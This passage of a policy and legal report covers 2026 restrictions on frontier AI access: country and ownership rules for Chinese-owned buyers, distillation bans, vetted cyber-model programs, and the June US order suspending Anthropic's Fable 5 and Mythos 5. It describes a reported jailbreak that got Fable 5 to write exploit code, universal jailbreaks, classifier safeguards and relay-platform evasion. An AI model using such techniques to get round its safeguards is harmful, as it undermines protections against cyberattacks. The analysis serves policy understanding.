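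Meduza also explains that the policy bars employees of companies registered in unsupported regions, even when the employees are in a supported country. If a company in Hangzhou sends a programmer to Singapore for a month, the programmer is not allowed to use Claude there. It is less clear whether the policy bars an engineer who works for the company's American subsidiary, because that employer is registered in the United States. It is also unclear how the policy treats a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore and owns a business there, because EconoTimes describes the test as where the owners are, and Meduza describes it as where they are from.

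Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI's terms have required its review and approval of services that give other users direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). This covers model routers, which pass each request to one of several models. An app does not need approval merely because it uses a model for its own features. Approved partners must meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. The change may hinder relay platforms, but it does not exclude Chinese-owned customers in supported countries.

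Google does not appear to have adopted an ownership rule either. It offers its services in Singapore and in Hong Kong, which OpenAI does not support, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026).

The table compares the four companies' terms. Microsoft's position comes from statements it made in 2024 and may have changed since.

| Company | Location | Ownership | Resale through cloud companies | Distillation |
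|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Serves listed countries and territories only; mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao are not listed | No ownership rule; Chinese-owned companies may buy in supported places | Services that pass on direct access need OpenAI's approval; in 2024 Microsoft sold the models under its own rules | Prohibited; OpenAI has cut off users it suspected |
| Google | Limits access by location; available in Hong Kong and Singapore | No ownership rule announced | Sells its models through its own cloud | Prohibited |
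| Microsoft | Served eligible businesses in mainland China from data centers elsewhere (2024) | No ownership rule mentioned in 2024 | Is itself a cloud seller of OpenAI's models | Said in 2024 that customers who trained their own models with the service broke its terms |
| Anthropic | Serves listed countries only; China is not listed | Excludes companies that owners in unsupported regions control or hold a majority of | Same rules for customers of cloud companies and authorized resellers | Prohibited without Anthropic's authorization |

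Anthropic has broadened its ban on distillation. Its 2024 terms for Google's cloud prohibited customers from training competing AI models. The company's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 2026, prohibits using Claude's outputs to train any AI model without permission.

### What follows from a breach

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the regional policy part of the contract with each business customer. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore therefore breaches the contract as soon as it opens an account, even if its use of Claude is harmless.

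Customers who break these rules usually lose their accounts. Anthropic reserves the right to warn customers, slow or limit their use, or suspend or terminate their access, even if it only suspects a violation. Its terms also apply to people who help others get around the policy, so a Singaporean company with no Chinese owners risks losing its account if it lets a Chinese partner use it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warns of lost access or "other penalties".

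The seller could also sue for breach of contract, but this may not be worth the trouble. It would have to identify the company behind the account and prove what the breach cost it. A subsidiary that paid for everything it used has probably caused little measurable loss. Distillation could do much more damage, but it would be hard for a court to work out how much of a rival model's value came from the copied answers. Even if the seller won, it might struggle to collect from a company whose assets are all in China.

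Breaking Anthropic's ownership rule is not in itself an export offense. Someone commits an export offense by breaking a government rule, for example by sending a controlled file abroad without the required license. Anthropic wrote the ownership rule itself, so BIS cannot fine anyone for breaking it, and Anthropic can make an exception for any customer it chooses, which it cannot do with a license requirement. A seller that fails to notice a Chinese-owned customer likewise does not break export law merely by failing to enforce its own terms.

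The same conduct can violate both export law and a company's terms. Anthropic's terms prohibit illegal use, so a customer that commits an export offense with Claude also breaches its contract. The license requirement for knowingly serving Chinese military intelligence applies regardless of the seller's terms. A customer who opens an account with forged documents may be committing fraud, which is also separate from export law.

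## April to December 2026: the models restricted by name

The companies' rules on country and ownership cover all the models they sell. In 2026 some individual models were also restricted, mostly because they had become very good at breaking into computers. In nearly every case the developer decided who could use the model. The exception was Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the US government restricted by law for 18 days in June.

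### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model at the time, without releasing it to the public. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that other developers' models would soon have similar abilities. In response, it started Project Glasswing to let the people responsible for important software find and repair flaws before attackers could use them.

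The partners Anthropic named at launch were American, among them Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations got access. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more and reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The new organizations were in more than fifteen countries, so foreign organizations were eligible, but Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule excluded Chinese-owned ones.

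No general law required Anthropic to hold the model back.

### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

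The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for releases. A participating developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order sets no rule about which foreign customers may buy the model afterwards.

The order also says that its section on model releases does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Agencies kept their powers under other laws, however, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

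### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

The most important safeguards on Fable 5 were classifiers, smaller AI systems that checked requests and answers for signs of misuse. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5 percent of sessions. Another classifier checked for distillation, so a Chinese developer with an account who was collecting answers in bulk might have received the weaker model's answers.

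At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It did not affect the company's other models.

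The order did not single out China. A bank in Toronto and an Indian programmer working in Texas lost the right to use Fable 5, as Chinese citizens did. Anthropic's terms already excluded customers in China and Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so the order mainly affected users the company had been willing to serve.

Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic shut the models down for everyone that day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A customer's location and payment method do not reveal citizenship. The shutdown also cut off anyone in China who had been using Fable 5 through a relay platform, which Anthropic's rules had forbidden but could not reliably prevent.

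Two weeks later, on June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the order in a letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, which Anthropic described as a set of US organizations. The permission also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

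Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if the government cared mostly about who was using the model, because Mythos 5 had few customers, all of them known, whereas Anthropic could not vouch for everyone with a Fable 5 account. For those few days, Chinese employees of listed American companies could lawfully use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained off limits to British users.

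The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again the next day in the countries it serves. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only for the listed American organizations, and it said it was still coordinating with the government about the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. Anthropic no longer needed a license to serve them, so this coordination was apparently voluntary.

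### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

The stated reason for the order was concern about foreign military intelligence, but Anthropic said the order gave no specifics. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic later identified the source as a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its Glasswing partners. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

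Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and no exploit code. The later account is less flattering to the company, but it also includes tests that support its case. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are right, a foreign intelligence service could already get everything the technique offered from a Chinese model.

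This is a good answer to Amazon's report, but an official who heard about one small gap could still reasonably have wondered what else was possible. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep an ordinary subscriber from using the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Officials had most reason to fear a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of those abilities at once. Anthropic reported at the launch that outside testers had not found one, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in brief testing. The company also thought that someone would probably find one eventually.

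But the same reasoning would apply to any capable model with safeguards, and Anthropic argued that such a standard would halt nearly all new releases. The company did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that the June order lacked a transparent process based on technical facts.

According to Axios's summary, the administration complained instead that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised concerns. Neither side has published enough to settle this. If the administration is right, the order was partly a way to get Anthropic's attention, which would help explain why it was so broad and so short.

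To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but flags more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also said that government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. If this describes their view accurately, it is unclear why the old safeguards had justified a shutdown.

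Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of these published commitments is about Chinese customers.

The company proposed a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, based on how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same things. Such a scale might have shortened the June dispute, but the two sides would still have had to agree on the evidence.

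### GPT-5.6 Sol

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna. At the government's request, it released them only to a small group of trusted partners, and it told the government who the partners were, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The Stack cited a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners, who used the models through Amazon's cloud.

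OpenAI had told officials in advance what the models could do. On one test of exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI judged Sol to be below the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework, but the test result helps explain the government's interest.

It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement was. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described it as voluntary, whereas Anthropic had to take its models offline. But The Next Web (2026), also citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer, which goes beyond the framework in the June 2 order. OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to agree, but refusing would have been risky while its main competitor's best models were offline on the government's orders.

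OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including partners abroad. The preview excluded almost everyone, Chinese-owned or not. It ended fairly soon, when OpenAI released Sol more widely in July, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). From then on, a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore could buy Sol on the same conditions as OpenAI's other models.

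### Special versions for vetted customers

Since the summer, all three leading developers have sold their general models widely and reserved versions with fewer safeguards for customers they have vetted. On August 10, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber for security researchers who have permission to attack systems in order to test them. It is available through the Daybreak program, which has two levels of access. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on some general models for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds the specialized cyber models.

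OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models carried out advanced hacking requests, such as getting around a login system. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 percent of them, the ordinary Sol 1.5 percent, and Sol with Blue access 2.0 percent. The gap mostly reflects how often the models refuse, and they differ much less in underlying skill. On a hard test of turning a known browser flaw into a full attack, Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limits. A Chinese-owned company that buys the ordinary Sol in Singapore therefore gets much of the same ability, but the model will nearly always refuse to use it for such work.

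OpenAI delayed its next general model, Astra, a few days before it launched GPT-5.6-Cyber. Astra had reached the Critical level in safety tests, according to an Axios report cited in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. By December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, were on general sale. Customers need no special approval to use either model with the standard safeguards, but an organization needs Daybreak Red approval to use GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals.

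GPT-6 Cyber is harder to get. OpenAI released it on November 5, initially to a small number of Daybreak Red customers, each of which needed separate approval. Shao reports that researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's Daybreak rules do not ban Chinese-owned applicants. Reviewers consider an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and whether the applicant can help strengthen security more widely. Paying for the service does not guarantee approval. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore could presumably apply, but OpenAI can refuse it without an ownership rule, and approval would be surprising given the US government's fears about hacking. Approved customers may not resell access or build it into products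 for others, so the subsidiary could not lawfully get it through an American partner either.

In July Google held back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a small specialized model. It found 55 confirmed flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, compared with 47 for the ordinary version, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview*. By November Google was also offering vetted security teams its much stronger Gemini 4 Argon without the usual restrictions on hacking. Teams get access through Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct and forbids sharing or reselling the models. The published criteria do not mention ownership or nationality.

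Since June, Anthropic has offered Fable models for general sale and Mythos models to vetted customers. It released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9. Security teams and biomedical researchers apply for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programs, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

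Biology is on the list because the same skills can serve medicine and weapons. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic had it predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This is useful for gene therapy, which uses harmless viruses to carry genes into cells, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Without specific training for the task, Anthropic's models did better than specialized protein models. When Fable 5 launched, it therefore passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker Opus 4.8.

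Customers who can buy only the Fable version get nearly the same performance in most other work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Its ownership rule, however, excludes Chinese-owned companies from both versions.

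### The position in December 2026

As of December 2026, no US government restriction on a named model is publicly known to be in force. An undisclosed one is possible, because the June order was a letter to a single company, and the public learned of it when Anthropic announced the shutdown. Anthropic's current description of Mythos 5.2 mentions only the company's own vetting.

The last column of the table covers ordinary commercial companies that are majority-owned by a Chinese group and based in a country the seller supports, such as Singapore. Companies that are blocked, or that work for Chinese military intelligence, face legal limits regardless of the model.

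| Model | Dates in 2026 | Who could use it | Who decided | Chinese-owned buyer in December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | From April 7; Mythos 5 replaced it in June | About 50 organizations, then about 150 more | Anthropic | Shut out by terms and vetting |
| Claude Fable 5 | Launched June 9; offline June 12; back July 1 | General public in supported countries | Government, June 12 to 30; otherwise Anthropic | Shut out by terms |
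| Claude Mythos 5 | Launched June 9; offline June 12; partly restored from June 26 | Glasswing partners; from June 26, listed US organizations first | Government, June 12 to 30; otherwise Anthropic | Shut out by terms and vetting |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Preview June 26; wider release in July | Reportedly 20 partners, then general customers | OpenAI, at the government's request during the preview | Not shut out by ownership |
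| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | From July | Vetted customers | Google | No ownership rule announced; depends on vetting |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | From August 10 | Approved Daybreak Red customers | OpenAI | No ownership rule; depends on vetting |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | From September 1 and November 9 | General public in supported countries | Anthropic | Shut out by terms |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | From September 1 and November 9 | Vetted security and life-science organizations | Anthropic | Shut out by terms and vetting |
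| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | On general sale by December | General customers, with standard safeguards | OpenAI | Not shut out by ownership; fewer refusals depend on vetting |
| GPT-6 Cyber | From November 5 | Daybreak Red customers with separate approval | OpenAI | No ownership rule; depends on vetting |
| Gemini 4 Argon without hacking restrictions | By November | Vetted security teams | Google | No ownership rule announced; depends on vetting |

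## June 2026: the legal basis of the order against Anthropic

The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lutnick cited two legal powers, but it is doubtful that either covers online use of an AI model. The Commerce Department withdrew the order before any court ruled on the question.

### What an is-informed letter does

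An is-informed letter tells one company that it needs a license for specified exports that it could otherwise make without one. Existing regulations allow BIS to notify exporters individually without publishing a new rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS uses such letters to avoid the delay of a rulemaking, in which the public can comment on a draft.

Until June, BIS had used "is informed" letters mostly for hardware. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has sent them fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and has often followed them with public restrictions. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) mentions that Nvidia received one in 2025 about products it was selling to China.

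The license requirement binds only the company that receives the letter, so OpenAI and Google could keep selling models with similar abilities. But the U.S. Code also forbids anyone to aid or cause a violation of an export order, so a cloud company that knowingly kept supplying Fable 5 to foreigners might have broken the law even though Lutnick had not written to it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised Anthropic's customers to look for internal tools that automatically sent foreign employees' requests to the two models.

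BIS does not publish these letters. The public learned the wording of this one only because Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) described a copy on June 15 and Bloomberg published the text the next day. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a license to send the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located".

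A "foreign person" is an individual who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or an organization not incorporated in the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary was therefore a foreign person, and so was its engineer in California. The group's subsidiary incorporated in Delaware was not a foreign person, but Anthropic's ownership rule still excluded it.

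Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer, and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". The company could apply for a license through BIS's website, but the regulation Lutnick cited requires BIS to review such applications with a presumption of denial. Anthropic negotiated instead and did not go to court.

### The two powers

The first authority Lutnick cited was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 4817 sets up a process in which several agencies jointly identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. They must consider whether foreign countries are developing the same technology, whether controls would hold back American developers, and whether controls would work. The process must also include a public notice and comment period.

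The Commerce Secretary then controls the technologies that the agencies have identified. Subsection (b)(1) allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", so Congress clearly had is-informed letters in mind. According to an export control expert cited by Reuters, the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

However, (b)(1) covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and the department does not seem to have said publicly that the agencies had identified models like Fable 5. The government could reply that an interim control is useful because it can come before a slow process has finished. But "interim" can also mean the time between identifying a technology and publishing a regulation on it, which fits the statutory sentence better. The history also favors this narrower reading. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry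 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* describes the section as Congress's choice of a regular interagency process with public comment.

The second authority was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. BIS created its military-intelligence controls in January 2021, in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021), to carry out an instruction in the 2018 act. Under 744.22(b), BIS may require a license for specific exports if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries or serve a military-intelligence purpose there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers ten countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS judges the risk itself and can require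 a license even if the exporter knows of no such customer. The section does not require public comment.

The regulation defines a military-intelligence use narrowly, as work such as developing, operating or repairing military equipment for an intelligence unit. Using a model to break into a foreign ministry's computers might not qualify. The narrow definition probably would not have helped Anthropic, because the risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence *user* is enough by itself. The regulation names the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department as one such user. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

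Section 4817 isn't limited to particular countries, but it depends on a process that may never have taken place. Section 744.22(b) doesn't require that process but applies only where there is a risk connected with ten countries. Both cover only exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so neither by itself makes online use an export.

### Treating a model as controlled technology

BIS had controlled model weights before, but Mayer Brown writes that the agency had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. Under export law, technology is always information needed for some other item, but Lutnick's letter did not name any item that Fable 5 is needed to build or use.

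The government's best answer is that a model consists of weights and the programs that run them, which BIS can surely control. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers weights the clearest fit for export law. If Anthropic had copied Fable 5's weights to a server in Singapore, few lawyers would have doubted that BIS could require a license.

But a control on weights would not have affected Anthropic's customers, who never receive them. As Rozenshtein points out, it would have affected the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it needed to fix the safeguards. The government therefore has a strong argument for controlling the weights, which were not leaving the company, but a weak one for stopping the service, as the order did.

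The Harvard Law Review essay treats entry 4E091, the listed control on model weights, as rescinded, but the entry was still legally in effect on June 12. Lutnick understandably relied on other powers, because his department had disavowed that control and it did not cover API use.

The essay also suggests a defense for Anthropic, because the EAR exempt software that a company has already distributed widely. That defense looks weak, since Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 without giving anyone a copy. Anthropic could hardly argue both that its customers never receive the model and that it has already distributed it.

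### Treating online use as an export

BIS had held since 2009 that remote use of software is generally not an export, and its opinions were still on its website in June. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026), the letter required a license for three kinds of transaction: sending the model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States.

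None of these plainly describes a customer who sends a question and gets an answer. On a literal reading, Anthropic might have been free to keep serving foreigners, but testing that reading under threat of prosecution would have been reckless. The second letter, on June 26, made the department's view clearer. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie 2026) quotes Lutnick as permitting trusted partners "to access" Mythos 5. He did this by lifting the license requirement for exports to them.

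The Harvard Law Review essay sets out the case against this view. Inside the United States, a deemed export requires a release of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely potential access is not a release. Someone who uses Fable 5 does not see its weights, design, or source code.

One objection is that distillation makes using a model equivalent to its release. Anthropic has warned that Chinese developers copy its models' abilities by collecting answers, so a large enough collection does transfer something of the model. The essay responds by comparing this to object code, which the EAR exclude from deemed exports even though programmers can laboriously work backwards from it to source code. Distillation also requires many questions, so it is a poor reason to treat a customer who asks ten as an importer of the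 model.

Rozenshtein discusses a better argument for the government, based on the model's answers. If an answer from Fable 5 contains information needed to develop or use controlled hacking tools, the answer may itself be technology, and the customer receives it. BIS conceded in 2014 that data returned from a server could involve an export of technology.

This would justify requiring a license for dangerous answers, but most answers are harmless. To block all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous ones. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends letting officials stop a possible export first and judge the technical merits later. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that answers the model has not yet written are only potential access, and that the letter restricted the models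 without mentioning any kind of answer.

Congress was also considering a bill, passed by the House in January, to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, since legislators sometimes write a bill to remove doubt about existing law.

Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the law behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the EAR lack this limit. However, the Commerce Secretary cannot use Section 4817, Lutnick's first authority, to control technology that the same protection covers, so the problem would have arisen there too.

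### A worldwide requirement on country-specific grounds

Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but he applied the order to every foreigner. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented.

The government can point out that diversion often runs through other countries. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account with a Singapore address or use a relay platform. Section 744.22 covers certain military-intelligence users "wherever located" and does not expressly limit license requirements to the ten countries. A rule against Chinese customers alone would have been easy to evade, because Anthropic could not reliably check nationality.

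On the other hand, the section allows BIS to restrict "specific exports" because of a risk, and an order covering exports to everyone outside the United States and many people inside it does not seem specific. The reasoning behind the order would also allow a worldwide restriction on almost any useful online product. The point about evasion weakens the order too, since an officer who can pass for a Singaporean can probably pass for an American, and the order let Americans keep using the models.

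Section 4817 gives the government more discretion. It requires the Secretary to consider which countries face restrictions and who might use the technology, but it does not limit a license requirement to those countries.

It is also unclear how much risk is "unacceptable". *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do from controlling it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic argued on the first basis, saying that weaker models could find the same flaws. Hoefer thinks the second basis deserves more respect than its critics give it, because a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. But the second basis would cover nearly every leading model, and the government restricted only Anthropic's.

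Hoefer also mentions a report that officials worried a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That would tie the order much more closely to its stated grounds, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington, D.C. (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The company asked the court to cancel the order and stop the government from enforcing it. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and that the model's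 answers were protected informational materials.

A week later the government lifted the controls and Legion dropped the case, so the court never decided whether the order was lawful. Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, describes the dismissal in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

Four members of the House, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on June 18. They asked twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, and requested answers by June 26. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether other developers had received similar letters. It is unclear whether Lutnick replied, and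 no reply appears to be public.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but that BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way before sending an is-informed letter.

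That is a good answer for section 744.22(b), which provides only that BIS may inform an exporter, but a poor one for section 4817, which requires interagency work earlier, when the government identifies the technology. Kessler's reported remarks do not explain how the department met that requirement.

Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm it, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. The government has not published the evaluation. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release, which makes it more important to know what they learned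 in the following three days.

### What the withdrawal left behind

BIS showed in June that it can cut off foreign users' access to a model within hours, whether or not its legal theory is sound. No court ruling or published rule is known to confirm that theory, and withdrawing the order did not require BIS to abandon it. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June 2 executive order. A developer that wants to release a model on time has good reason to cooperate even if it expects to win in court eventually.

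A narrower letter is probably the more realistic danger for Chinese buyers. BIS could, for example, tell OpenAI that it needs a license to provide a particular model to companies headquartered in China and their subsidiaries abroad. Such a letter would fit the country-specific grounds of section 744.22(b) much better than the June order did, but it would still depend on the doubtful claim that online use is an export. It might also be easier to obey, at least for Anthropic, which according to HSF Kramer changed its privacy policy during the dispute to say it may collect citizenship and nationality data.

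Mayer Brown suggests a more regular route through 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce Control List for items that BIS wants to control before it has worked out a permanent entry. BIS would publish a description of the models that concern it, and the requirement would then apply to every developer whose model fits. OpenAI and Google would know whether their models were covered, and a Chinese-owned customer could see which models were likely to become unavailable.

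BIS would first have to define in technical terms what makes a model dangerous. That is harder than counting training operations, and the government's new measure of hacking ability is classified. A 0Y521 entry also would not settle whether online use is an export. Listing a model there would clearly let BIS control the transfer of its weights, but a customer in Shanghai who only sent the model questions could still argue that nothing on the list had left the United States.

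## July 2026: sales to the Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese groups

Ten days after the government lifted its order on Anthropic's models, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three groups were on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it says are tied to China's military. The sales broke no US law, because the list does not restrict what American companies may sell.

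### What the companies confirmed

Both sellers confirmed the sales to the newspaper. OpenAI said it blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it said, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. Google cited its terms of use, under which it offers its services in Singapore and Hong Kong and forbids distillation. Baidu declined to comment, and Alibaba and Tencent did not reply.

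OpenAI also disclosed that in June it had suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba, whom it suspected of distillation. It disclosed this only after the Financial Times contacted it, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*. It is unclear whether those users worked for the Singapore subsidiary.

Neither seller is known to have said how much the subsidiaries bought, which models they used, or what they used them for. These details matter because a subsidiary that sent millions of programming tasks and kept the answers could help its parent train a rival model, while a few hundred office workers drafting emails would give Washington little to worry about. It is also unclear when the sales began. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list only in June, so some of the sales may have happened before then.

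Chinese groups have ordinary commercial reasons to have subsidiaries in Singapore. Ang (2026), in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, describes the city as a common first step abroad for companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which offer AI researchers with doctorates up to $273,000 a year there. The head of sales at a data company told her that some of his Chinese customers' researchers cannot leave China without informing the government, so the customers need local staff. OpenAI also opened a regional office in Singapore in 2024, and in May 2026 it committed 300 million Singapore dollars (about $234 million) to the country's AI industry.

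### Why the sales were legal

Selling ordinary online access to the parent company in China would also have been legal under US law, because BIS's view that such use exports no software applies wherever the customer is. OpenAI's own terms exclude the parent. The News International explained that US export controls apply to particular organizations and places, and that Singapore is not a restricted place. This is true, but it wrongly suggests that the same sale to the parent would have been illegal.

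Google does business in Hong Kong, which US export controls treat as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes in its account of the November chip rule. If online use counted as an export, Google would have to consider the rules for China when it served a customer in Hong Kong, and Singapore's more favorable status would not change that.

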